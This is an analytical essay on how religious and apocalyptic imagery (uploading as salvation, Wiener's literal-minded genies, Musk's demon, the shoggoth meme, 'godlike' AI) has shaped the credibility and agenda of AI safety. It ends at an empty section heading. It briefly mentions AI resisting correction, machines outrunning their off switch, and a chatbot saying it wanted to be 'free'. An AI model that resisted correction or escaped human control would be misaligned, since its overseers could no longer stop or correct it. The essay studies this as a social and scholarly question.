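# How religious and apocalyptic framing has shaped the credibility and research agenda of AI safety

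## AI safety, and the sociology of religion and science

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Many people in the field worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. Some think such a system could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, which they call an existential risk. Since the field began, people have used religious language both to convey this warning and to dismiss it. Two separate bodies of sociological research are relevant to AI safety: long-standing work on groups that expect the end of the world, and work on how scientists decide who counts as a scientist.

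People disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simplest definition, that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They find that this definition fits poorly with how people in the field talk. It would include research on biased hiring software, which few people would describe in apocalyptic terms. The religious language is mostly about extinction and loss of control, so the history below focuses on that part of the field.

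### From the Singularity Institute to the AI companies

In January 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, published "The Singularitarian Principles". The Singularity is a hypothesized point at which self-improving machines change the world beyond prediction. On July 27 of that year, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives its original goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". Yudkowsky assumed at the time that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. By about 2003 he had dropped that assumption, and the institute turned to what researchers now call alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers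 or users intend.

For some years this mostly meant writing, talking to intellectuals and co-hosting a conference, the Singularity Summit, according to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that later funded MIRI. From late 2006 Yudkowsky also wrote for Overcoming Bias, a group blog on human rationality, alongside the economist Robin Hanson. In February 2009 his posts there became the starting material for a new forum, LessWrong. Some of its users came from his mailing list for transhumanists, people who hope to overcome the limits of the human body through technology, according to *History of Less Wrong*. The rationalist community grew up around this forum and Yudkowsky's writing, which included a very long Harry Potter fan fiction. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that many prominent alignment researchers credit those writings with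 their decision to join the field.

Much of the money for AI safety came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces the resulting community to the ideas of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety, and describes how those ideas spread through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

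AI safety also developed along a more academic route. In a 2003 paper, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, popularized the paperclip maximizer, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses up everything else, including people, to make more. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued more generally that a machine that reached human ability might improve itself quickly, resist correction and pursue a goal that nobody would have chosen for it. The book reached readers who would never have opened LessWrong. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a center for AI safety at Berkeley, and MIRI added a machine learning agenda to its older, highly theoretical one. DeepMind and OpenAI also hired people to work on alignment. Most academics still kept away. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that they had regarded the field as "very fringe".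 Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compared their wariness to being suspicious of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

The warnings became front-page news in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

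In late 2026 the field is no longer marginal. AI companies and well-funded nonprofits do much of the research, and the best-known training program for newcomers is nearly as hard to get into as Harvard, according to Transformer. MIRI, which began by trying to speed AI up, has given up on solving alignment in time. It calls human extinction "the default outcome" and wants AI development to stop until someone has solved the problem.

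### The vocabulary of endings

An eschatology is a doctrine about the end of history and what follows it, and a person can hold one calmly for a lifetime. In *City of God*, written in the early fifth century, Augustine anticipated a Last Judgment, but he interpreted the return of Christ in a highly spiritual way and encouraged medieval theologians to do the same.

Apocalypticism adds urgency through the belief that the present order will soon end in a catastrophe that reveals or brings a new one. The Greek word *apokalypsis* means a disclosure. The biblical book of Daniel, from the second century BCE, is an early apocalyptic text, and later readers used it to predict the fall of the Roman Empire, as CenSAMM's *Apocalypticism* (2021) recounts. CenSAMM, a research center for apocalyptic and millenarian movements, defines apocalypticism more loosely, to cover belief in the "impending or possible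 destruction of the world". That definition seems too loose to be much use here, because anyone who works on asteroid defense believes such destruction is possible.

Millenarianism is the expectation of a sudden, collective and total transformation of this world. The leaders of the Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864, which nearly brought down China's Qing dynasty, mixed Buddhist and Christian hopes of this kind, according to CenSAMM's *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* (2021). In the historian Norman Cohn's classic definition, believers expect a salvation that is collective, on earth, imminent, total, and brought about by agents they consciously regard as supernatural. Later scholars relaxed several of these criteria, partly so they could discuss secular movements.

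CenSAMM was funded by the Panacea Society, an English millenarian group founded in 1919 that believed the Garden of Eden was in Bedford. The society's last member died in 2012. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) describes a 2018 conference on AI and the apocalypse, where scholars met on the society's lawn. Robert Geraci had by then argued that popular writers on robotics borrowed the structure of their hopes from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts.

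Sociologists also have terms for commitments and communities that need not involve beliefs about the future. Implicit religion means secular commitments that serve some of the functions of religion, such as giving life a purpose. A high-demand group asks for much of its members' time, money, loyalty and private life; the term is more neutral than "cult".

### Catastrophic, progressive and avertive

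Catherine Wessinger, a scholar of religion, sorts millennial movements by how their members expect collective salvation to arrive. In the catastrophic type, members believe that people and society are steadily declining, and that a superhuman agent must destroy the present world before creating a better one for the chosen. In the progressive type, they believe humans can bring about this salvation themselves by following a divine or superhuman plan. In *Why Study Millennialism Today?*, Wessinger (2024) warns that "progressive" does not mean gentle or gradual. She classes Mao's Great Leap Forward, in which some thirty million people starved, as progressive.

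Neither catastrophic nor progressive millennialism describes AI safety well. Catastrophic millennialists believe the destruction is necessary to bring about a new world, but AI safety researchers expect no new world after extinction. Progressive millennialism fits the Singularity Institute of 2000, and it fits people who want superintelligence built quickly better than those who warn against it.

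The folklorist Daniel Wojcik (2011), in *Avertive Apocalypticism*, describes a further type, in which believers predict imminent destruction but hold that people can prevent it by taking specific actions. Wessinger suggested the term "avertive apocalypticism" to him. Veronica Lueken, a Catholic visionary in Queens, New York, reported messages from the Virgin Mary for more than twenty years. She warned that a comet and a third world war, among other disasters, would kill three-quarters of mankind unless people prayed, did penance and returned to the traditional faith. Wojcik's secular examples include Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), on nuclear war, and Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), on pesticides. Both writers forecast disaster to get people to prevent it. Wojcik uses the term "avertive millennialism" when believers also expect a golden age after they avert the disaster.

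Avertive apocalypticism is the category that fits AI safety most closely. People in the field typically hold that catastrophe may be near, that it depends on what humans do, and that the right technical or political work could prevent it. Those who also expect an aligned superintelligence to end disease and poverty come close to the millennial variant. But the fit proves less than it may seem to, because in most of Wojcik's cases a god, a prophet or a visitor from space prescribes the remedy, and human effort counts only if it follows the prescription. AI safety has no such authority behind its remedies. It belongs with the secular cases of Schell and Carson, to whom Wojcik gives a paragraph before leaving such cases largely to future research. Calling AI safety avertive therefore likens it to nuclear disarmament and environmentalism as much as to Lueken.

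Avertive warnings are hard to check because anyone who gives one can say afterwards that heeding it prevented the catastrophe, and sometimes this will be true. In March 1990, members of the Church Universal and Triumphant went into fallout shelters in Montana because their leader, Elizabeth Clare Prophet, had warned that nuclear war was a serious possibility then. When no war came, she told them that their prayers and preparations had prevented it. If AI causes no catastrophe, safety researchers will be able to make the same kind of claim. An outsider could check it only by asking which precaution stopped which failure.

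### How scientists draw the line

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn studied how scientists separate science from non-science in practice, when money and authority depend on it, rather than trying to define the difference as philosophers had. He called the arguments scientists use to do this boundary work. *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) takes as its main example John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist and public lecturer who wanted more public support for research and saw the clergy and engineers as obstacles. Against the clergy, Tyndall described science as empirical and useful, and he backed a proposal to test prayer by directing the nation's prayers at one hospital and comparing its death rates before and after. When he argued against engineers, he described science as theoretical and worth doing for its own sake. Tyndall stressed whichever qualities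 suited his argument against each rival, but Gieryn does not accuse him of bad faith, since science has all of them.

Scientists also use boundary work to expel people who claim to be colleagues. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, George Combe promoted phrenology, the reading of character from the bumps on a skull, as the basis for a true approach to Christianity. The city's anatomists replied that he had put a quasi-religious mission ahead of the dispassionate search for knowledge. They also complained that his theories were too vague to test and that he appealed to public opinion instead of deferring to experts. Combe failed to get the university's chair of logic, the Edinburgh School of Arts barred phrenologists from its lecture halls, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a section. Physiological psychologists adopted some ideas from phrenology's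 founder, Franz Joseph Gall, without accepting Combe as a colleague.

Gieryn's account shows that critics attacked phrenology for religious ambition separately from complaining about its evidence, and that the penalty was the loss of posts, rooms and audiences. Because phrenology was mostly wrong, its fate is not evidence that boundary work keeps out true ideas.

Even being right would not have been enough to protect Combe. *Cordelia's Love* (Shapin, 1995) surveys research on how scientific claims become credible. Its title refers to *King Lear*, in which Cordelia answers her father's demand for a declaration of love with the plain truth, and he disinherits her. As The New York Review of Books summarizes the point, validity does not equal credibility. Credibility also depends on what kind of person listeners consider a good witness and what kind of language persuades them.

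AI safety researchers have lost credibility in ordinary ways that can be explained without religion. Many post their results on LessWrong because even a fast conference takes about three months. In 2023 Krueger collected the reasons that researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding the usual machine learning venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. By skipping peer review, they also gave up some of the trust that comes with it.

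### Resemblance, truth and effect

Arguments about AI safety and religion usually conflate three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether AI safety resembles a religion in its stories, practices or communities. The second is whether any such resemblance bears on the truth of its members' claims. The third is whom the religious language attracted, whom it repelled, and what research it encouraged.

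*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) shows how easily a writer can go from saying that AI warnings resemble religion to judging whether they are true. It describes a six-stage millenarian plot (a soiled world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, an intervention, a utopia), finds every stage in talk about AI, and concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties". Nothing in the essay connects the comparison to that conclusion. The comparison is also loose, because the prophecy that AI will free people from their mortal bodies comes from optimists, while the threat of extinction comes from people who warn against building it. Many people in AI safety today believe only the middle stages of the plot, though some early transhumanists did believe most of it.

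J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen, who study religion at the University of Toronto, write in the Social Science Research Council's *Digital intervention* that the myth of a coming "robot God" captures the conversation about AI's risks and diverts it from the growing power of corporations. This is a claim about the myth's effect, and whether it is true doesn't depend on whether the danger is real. Testing it would require finding out what people would have discussed without the myth, which Scott and Klassen do not try to do.

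Researchers at Princeton CITP, a technology policy center, argue that anyone evaluating AI safety's claims must understand the culture that combines those claims with moral convictions. This seems right as advice on where to look for bias, but evaluators still have to check whether the bias is there.

### Separating the language from the claim

The effects of religious language are the hardest of these topics to study, because such language and alarming claims usually appear together. Suppose a speaker says that engineers are summoning a demon that will end the world, and the audience then trusts the speaker less. The demon metaphor may have put them off, or they might have reacted the same way to a dry statement that AI may cause human extinction.

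A little notation helps. Write T(claim, wording) for the audience's average trust in the speaker, where the claim is mild or extreme and the wording plain or religious. A comparison of a fiery prophet with a cautious engineer yields T(extreme, religious) − T(mild, plain), which is the sum of two differences:

- T(extreme, religious) − T(extreme, plain), the effect of the wording
- T(extreme, plain) − T(mild, plain), the effect of the claim

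Only the top line provides information about religious language, and working it out requires an extreme claim made in plain words, which is the case the historical record most often lacks. Causation can also run in the other direction. If critics use the word "religion" only for claims they already disbelieve, the word will be associated with low credibility without having caused it.

The cleanest remedy is an experiment in which researchers give randomly chosen readers the same prediction in different wordings and measure belief, trust and willingness to act. Keeping the prediction the same is difficult because "apocalypse" may suggest to a reader that the disaster is certain or close. Experimenters would have to test their texts beforehand until readers took the same probability and date from each. The result is also hard to predict, and scholars of climate politics already disagree about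 apocalyptic language. One view is that talk of a "climate apocalypse" carries so much biblical fatalism that it leaves people passive, whereas *The Apocalypse from Below* (Davidson, 2024) defends activists who use such language.

Before-and-after comparisons use real audiences. The ideal case is an organization that changes its vocabulary on a known date but keeps its message, compared with a similar organization that changes nothing. The Singularity Institute is a possible case because it dropped "Singularity" from its name in 2013, but it also moved its main effort from public writing to technical research that year. If academics took MIRI more seriously afterwards, the new name and the new work are equally good explanations.

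Researchers can also compare AI safety with other fields whose members warn of disaster, such as nuclear disarmament or pandemic preparedness, but these fields differ in more than their vocabulary. In 2008, some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the planet, and Wojcik records online appeals for prayers to prevent it. As with AI, people feared a machine that scientists had built, but physicists at the collider rejected the warning, while the heads of leading AI companies signed a warning about AI. If the public responded differently to the two warnings, the reason might be who was speaking, much more than the words they used.

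An experiment can record how a reader reacts to a paragraph within minutes, but it cannot rerun the years in which a generation of researchers decided what to work on. Evidence about those decisions has to come from grant records, early research agendas and what the people involved say about their own choices.

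## Who used images of summoning, apocalypse and salvation

The first writers to describe advanced AI in the language of salvation were looking forward to its arrival. People who talked of genies and demons were usually giving a warning, and both groups have used apocalyptic language. Some people use religious images to describe their own beliefs, while critics use them to describe beliefs they reject and journalists add them to make stories livelier. As people repeat a quotation, it can shift from one of these uses to another.

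### Salvation by uploading

Hans Moravec, a roboticist who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote about moving a human mind into a machine as early as 1978, in the magazine *Analog*. He developed the idea in *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a much larger audience in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Both expected computer hardware to improve exponentially until machines matched human intelligence and soon far surpassed it. They thought people would keep up by copying their minds into machines, which enthusiasts call uploading.

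Some of the ideas behind these images were older and had no religious content. Geraci and Robinson mention the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who wrote about a technological singularity in 1958, and Irving Good, who described an "intelligence explosion" in 1966. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave "Singularity" its current meaning. According to *The Singularity*, an article in the journal Cosmos and History, he had in mind a black hole's event horizon, because an outside observer can learn nothing about what happens behind it. The comparison is an odd basis for a promise of salvation because it implies that nobody can know what comes after the Singularity, yet Moravec and Kurzweil described that future in detail.

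Geraci (2008) compared popular books on AI with early Jewish and Christian apocalypses in *Apocalyptic AI* and found three shared elements: alienation within the world, a desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. The ancient writers' alienation came from the evil that made good people suffer, while Moravec and Kurzweil's came from having a body, according to *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010). Humans learn slowly, forget quickly and then die, and Moravec thought the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" was the worst thing about dying. The two men expected a virtual world instead of God's kingdom, and minds running as software instead of glorified bodies.

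The parallel extends to resurrection. Moravec and Kurzweil expected to bring back the dead by simulating them very closely. They thought of a person as a pattern, so a good enough replica would be that person. Moravec also predicted two stages of paradise, as in the Christian tradition where Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years before the final destruction and the New Jerusalem. Robots would first support people in a "comfortable tribalism" resembling Eden, and uploaded minds would later spread through the universe.

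Almost none of these authors believed in the God of the Bible. Their guarantee came from Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns, which holds that orderly systems, including human culture, grow exponentially. Kurzweil openly called the work a "spiritual quest", and when a reporter asked him in 2025 whether AI was his religion, he eventually said yes.

This story combines three separate claims: that machines will surpass human intelligence, that a person can survive being copied into one, and that the result will be good. The language of salvation makes them feel like one claim, so faster computers seem to bring immortality closer. Machines have since become far more capable, but that isn't evidence either way on whether a replica of a dead woman would be her. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who worries a great deal about superintelligence, told the Associated Press that the scientific case for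 ideas like Kurzweil's is "in no way stronger than the case for a religious afterlife". The story also treats the new world as the inevitable result of evolution, which would leave safety researchers with nothing to do.

Geraci also makes the stronger claim that these beliefs come from the Jewish and Christian apocalyptic tradition. The parallels alone cannot establish that, since people who do not want to die might arrive at the idea of uploading independently of that tradition. His better evidence is a comparison with Japan, where Shinto priests performed rituals when factories introduced industrial robots, and where the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. According to Geraci, Japanese writers on robotics welcomed machines into this world and did not look to them for escape from it. The contrast is suggestive, but it rests on two cultures, and Geraci himself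 asked for considerably more data. Ali (2019), in *'White Crisis' and/as 'Existential Risk,' or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence*, objects that Geraci's account leaves out race and colonial history.

It is hard to say how many people in technology believed any of this. In a survey that Geraci ran partly through the website robots.net, 30 percent of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one of the books, though those who had read Kurzweil did not necessarily agree with him. At Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told Geraci that they had never discussed the claims before. Most contributors to a 2008 special report on the Singularity in the engineers' magazine *IEEE Spectrum* thought it was a long way off at best. Kurzweil nevertheless had an audience in Congress, where he spoke in favor of a nanotechnology bill that became law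 in 2003, and a congressional committee discussed the Singularity in a 2007 report.

### Wiener's literal-minded magic

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), used tales of magic as warnings well before Moravec wrote about uploading. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950, he advised that anyone who finds a djinnee in a bottle had better leave it there. He used the tales to make a more technical point in a December 1959 lecture, which *Science* published in May 1960.

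That lecture, Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), starts its argument with checkers programs that learned from past games and could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play. A machine could therefore already escape its maker's effective control within a narrow task. Machines also act faster than people can work out what they are doing, so an operator with a working off switch might not know until too late that it was time to use it. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient may have sound muscles but be unable to stand because he cannot sense his body's position.

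Wiener then turned to stories about magic, which he called "literal-minded". The sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop, and he might have drowned if he had needed to look up the counterspell in his master's library. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son. Wiener made the same point about machines. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he noticed, and a machine that learned war from a badly designed war game might win "a nominal victory on points" and lose the country.

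This is recognizably the problem that alignment researchers work on, and *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a post on LessWrong, notes the overlap. Bostrom's paperclip maximizer is more or less Wiener's bottle factory, except that it kills everyone instead of bankrupting the owner. Wiener's tales distort the problem little because he always gave the engineering version alongside them. They do make it look more final than it often is, since a wish can't be taken back, while an engineer can usually change a program and try again. Wiener would reply that a fast enough machine leaves no time for a second try.

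One of Wiener's examples doesn't fit, though. The genie whom the fisherman frees in the *Arabian Nights* is dangerous because he has sworn to kill whoever releases him, not because he is literal-minded. Wiener listed this story alongside the others as if it taught the same lesson, so the confusion between a servant who obeys too exactly and a spirit who means harm goes back at least to 1960.

In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener compared the misuse of automation to sorcery. He argued that sorcery was a sin because the sorcerer used great powers for base purposes, and that someone who used automation for personal profit or to start a nuclear war would be committing the modern equivalent. He especially criticized the "gadget worshiper", who likes machines because they never talk back and because he can blame them for a disastrous decision. In this version, the danger comes from the person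 using the machine, which may be working exactly as he intended.

### Musk's demon

At an MIT aeronautics symposium on October 24, 2014, someone asked Elon Musk whether he planned to enter the field of artificial intelligence. He replied that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and that he was increasingly inclined to favor regulatory oversight, perhaps at the international level. "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon," he said. He reminded the audience of stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon but fails.

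Musk plainly meant the demon image as his own, and it took up a few seconds of an answer about regulation. The press focused on the image, though Fortune's *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like summoning the demon* (2014) also reported his call for regulation. Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares AI research to satanic ritual* printed the full exchange, but its headline implied satanism, while the man in Musk's image was using holy water to protect himself. HotHardware, another technology site, used the headline *Could It Be SATAN?!*. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research center at Cambridge, gave the same remarks a much drier headline, *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*. Musk's alarm also brought money into the field within months.

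Musk's demon is a partly accurate description of the technical problem. Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behavior line by line, and nobody can fully predict what those systems will do. The pentagram is also an apt image for a safeguard, because the summoner designs it against the demon he imagines and finds out whether it works only when something is standing inside it. Musk's joke fairly targets the summoner's confidence.

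But a summoned demon already exists, with its own character and hatred, whereas an AI system is created and gets its tendencies from training. Developers can change those tendencies, though imperfectly and sometimes without noticing what else they have changed. The central worry in AI safety also does not require malice. Wiener's bottle factory, for example, ruins its owner without any ill will. A listener who takes the demon image seriously may therefore find no hatred in the machine and conclude that there is nothing to fear.

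The demon-summoning metaphor also fits Musk's own proposal badly, since it implies that AI development should stop, while he proposed a national regulator. Instead of stopping, he helped found OpenAI in 2015 and personally recruited Ilya Sutskever, who became its chief scientist.

Andrej Karpathy, another early OpenAI researcher, has also spoken of "summoning", but without the dread. In an October 2025 post quoted in lnebres's *speaking with ghosts*, he wrote that research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, "is about summoning ghosts". By ghosts he meant imperfect replicas distilled from humanity's documents, as opposed to animals. By saying where the summoned thing comes from, Karpathy corrects part of Musk's picture. He was not predicting an imminent catastrophe, either. Patel's interview with him that month is titled *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a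 decade away*.

### The shoggoth and its mask

A shoggoth is a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness* (1936), a gelatinous mass that changes shape and grows sense organs to suit its task. In the story, an ancient race creates shoggoths as slaves, and its civilization collapses as a result. *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, by Goujon and Ricci of Sciences Po in Paris, traces the comparison between shoggoths and AI through 1,271 posts and 630 images from X. In their account, the comparison began in 2015 with DeepDream, a Google program that filled photographs with eyes and animal parts. A Reddit user looking at one of these pictures asked whether it had "created Shoggoth". At that stage, the comparison was with the picture, not with the network that made it.

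The famous version appeared on December 31, 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. An X user called TetraspaceWest posted a crude drawing of two identical creatures with tentacles and many eyes. One was labeled "GPT-3", the name of OpenAI's language model. The other was labeled "GPT-3 + RLHF" and wore a small smiley-face mask. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a stage of training in which people rate a model's answers and the developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters like. A more elaborate drawing from February 2023 assigned a body part to each stage of training: a gaping mass for the first stage, on a vast quantity of internet text; a human face for further training on a smaller, more selective set; and the smiley for RLHF.

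AI researchers adopted the shoggoth joke, and Yudkowsky, Karpathy and Musk all picked it up. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, used the February drawing to explain training in a series of posts that drew nearly 700,000 views. An AI executive with a shoggoth sticker on his laptop told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it was "the most important meme in A.I.", according to an extract in Genetic Literacy Project's *What is the Shoggoth?* (2023). Goujon and Ricci think the image taught outsiders how developers train a language model and identified anyone who posted it, or owned the mug or the soft toy, as part of the community.

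The shoggoth is a better image than the demon in that somebody made it. It also reflects the fact that a model trained to predict every kind of text can produce every kind of character, and that RLHF makes one polite character much more likely without anyone having understood the rest. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in January 2023 that alignment theory's older terms "agent", "oracle" and "genie" were therefore a poor fit for systems like GPT. He preferred to call such systems "simulators", following a LessWrong post by a writer known as Janus.

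The mask in the drawing is misleading. Removing a mask leaves the face underneath unchanged, but RLHF changes the network itself, so ChatGPT does not contain an unaltered GPT-3. The mask also encourages people to treat any strange output as the model's true self. *Behold the AI shoggoth*, by Farrell and Shalizi, retells how a friend in the industry congratulated Roose on "glimpsing the shoggoth" after Microsoft's Bing chatbot told him it wanted to be "free" and "alive". If Alexander is right about simulators, Roose had met another character, which was no more the model's real self than the polite assistant is.

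It is also not obvious that the shoggoth is alien. TetraspaceWest's drawing was a reply to a post that called GPT-3 a mirror, which would make the monstrous part human writing. Farrell and Shalizi similarly compare the shoggoth to markets and bureaucracies, which also condense what millions of people know into a usable form. Shalizi (2023) adds that language models are closer to library catalogs than to individual minds. That comparison is a useful corrective to the image of a hidden monster, but it goes too far in the other direction now that companies run these models as agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, which library catalogs have never done.

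### Apocalypse from inside the industry

Decades ago, Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist who taught at MIT, combined apocalyptic fear with hope for AI. According to Labowe-Stoll's *The Deep Spiritual History of AI*, he became convinced that AI was mankind's only salvation. He also bought a Caribbean island and fortified it for survival. After ChatGPT came out, people with far more influence over the technology began to talk in similar ways. In April 2023, the investor Ian Hogarth published a Financial Times article titled "We must slow down the race to God-like AI".

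Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies most current AI, left Google in 2023 and began warning the public. "It really is godlike," he said in an interview for the Associated Press's *AI Apocalypse?* (2025). He was talking about power, not suggesting that anyone should worship it. He expects religion to be in trouble if people create beings that can think for themselves, because humans would no longer seem special. His aim in speaking out is political, as he wants the public to understand the risks and put pressure on politicians.

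OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has used religious language more warmly. He has called his company's technology a "magic intelligence in the sky". Labowe-Stoll reports that in 2024 Altman told developers in London that he prayed to be on God's side, a line usually attributed to Abraham Lincoln, and that this work felt like "being on the side of the angels". His most far-reaching statement in the Associated Press article uses no religious language. He said in a TED interview that people alive now are living through the transition in which humans stop being the smartest thing on the planet.

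Calling AI "godlike" implies that it may come to outperform people at nearly everything, and that this could end or remake civilization. But the word exaggerates greater ability into omnipotence. A system could be much better than any human at science and persuasion and still need electricity, make mistakes and lose to another system. Someone who imagines a god may overlook these limits, and therefore most of the practical ways of keeping control.

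The most quoted apocalyptic story about a laboratory leader concerns Sutskever. According to the journalist Karen Hao, he was explaining a plan to a group of new OpenAI researchers in the summer of 2023 when he began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker". One of them interrupted to ask what bunker, and Sutskever replied, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people). He added that getting into it would be optional. Two more of Hao's sources confirmed that he often mentioned a bunker, according to the extracts in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*

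The word "rapture" came from the researcher who had been in the room, not from Sutskever. The researcher told Hao that Sutskever belonged to a group of people who believe that building AGI "will bring about a rapture", and added, "Literally, a rapture." In the Christian belief the researcher was alluding to, Christ takes the faithful up to heaven, in most versions before a time of disasters on earth. The researcher may also have been echoing "the rapture of the nerds", an old insult for belief in the Singularity. Sutskever's reason for the bunker was quite different. He predicted, perhaps grandiosely, that governments everywhere would want so powerful a technology and that the scientists who had built it would need protection from states and their spies.

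Journalists then began to combine the bunker with the rapture. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) kept the two separate in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* and gave Sutskever's actual reason for the bunker, although they or their editor added "doomsday" to the headline. VICE's *OpenAI co-founder wanted a doomsday bunker in case AGI caused the rapture* later presented the two as a single plan. That plan is inconsistent with the theology of the rapture, in which Christ takes people up to heaven, where they would not need a bunker.

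Sutskever's behavior at company events is better evidence that he himself borrowed religious forms. He reportedly led employees in chants of "Feel the AGI!" and burned an effigy of an "unaligned" AI at a retreat. Even this is ambiguous, because sports teams also chant, and burning the effigy might have been a joke, a ritual or some of each.

The main images, with the claims behind them, compare as follows.

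| Image | Main speakers | Technical claim | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvation by uploading | Moravec, Kurzweil | Machines will surpass human intelligence, and minds can move into them | Progress in computing seems to make immortality likely and a good outcome inevitable |
| Literal-minded magic | Wiener | A machine may pursue a badly stated goal faster than people can stop it | A wish is irrevocable, while engineers can often correct a program |
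| The demon | Musk | Developers may start something they cannot control | The malice exists before the machine does |
| The shoggoth | TetraspaceWest, then many AI researchers | Training a model to be polite leaves much of it unexplained | One true self hides behind a removable mask |
| Godlike AI | Hogarth, Hinton | AI may outperform people at nearly everything | Greater ability becomes omnipotence |

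### Critics, rivals and reporters

Krysta Fauria's August 2025 article for the Associated Press is the best-known collection of such language. It includes a box of quotations from eight people under the heading "How Silicon Valley talks about AI religion". Only one of them, the investor Peter Thiel, relates technology to the Bible as his own view. Hinton talks about the future of religion. The quotations from Kurzweil, Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, contain no religious vocabulary. Kurzweil predicts that people will be a million times more powerful by 2045, and Amodei hopes for the defeat of most diseases and a renaissance of liberal democracy.

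The other three speakers are critics, and they make most of the religious comparisons. Tegmark compares the heads of the four big American AI companies to prophets, each with his own version of the Gospel, who all say the technology is so dangerous that they alone must build it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta says people in the industry talk "as if they think they're creating God or something". Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the harms of AI, likens the appeal of these ideas to that of cults.

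None of the three is a neutral observer. Tegmark leads the Future of Life Institute, which wants to slow AI companies down, and Zuckerberg was promoting his own company's AI at the time. Both believers in AI risk and skeptics make the comparison to religion. Tegmark, for example, thinks the danger is real and calls the race to build superintelligence "pseudoreligious."

Some of the remaining religious language is the reporter's own. Fauria calls Hinton a "modern-day prophet" and refers to "the growing cult of AI". In a July 2025 broadcast, Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman*, the host Amy Goodman said that people had seen Altman as a prophet after he warned Congress about AI, and spelled out the word to distinguish it from "profit", which she discussed next. Geraci also linked prophecy to profit, telling the Associated Press that this kind of vision "wasn't really generating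 a lot of money" twenty years ago, whereas Altman now has a financial incentive to say that AGI is close. He added that language he once found very weird is now "kind of everywhere". He has followed the subject for longer than almost anyone, so his impression carries some weight, but neither he nor Fauria counted how often such language appears. A reporter looking for religious quotations would find them even if they were rare.

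Labowe-Stoll's essay collects a larger set of examples, from the logician George Boole, who believed his mathematics would reveal the mind of God, to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about an AI that punishes people who did not help create it. Much of this history is accurate. Boole was devout, and a former Google engineer did found a church for the worship of AI in 2015. But two of the prominent examples, Alan Turing and Arthur Mensch, rejected the religious ideas the essay links them to. Labowe-Stoll writes that Turing did not reject the "theological objection" to thinking machines, the argument that only beings with immortal souls can think. In his 1950 paper, Turing began his answer by saying that he was "unable to accept any part of this", and he used theological terms only to rebut the objection. The essay also presents Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, as having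 said that AI is "about creating God". Speaking to The New York Times in 2024, Mensch was describing how other people talk about AGI, and he went on to say that he was an atheist and did not believe in AGI.

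## Does resembling a religion make a warning less likely to be true?

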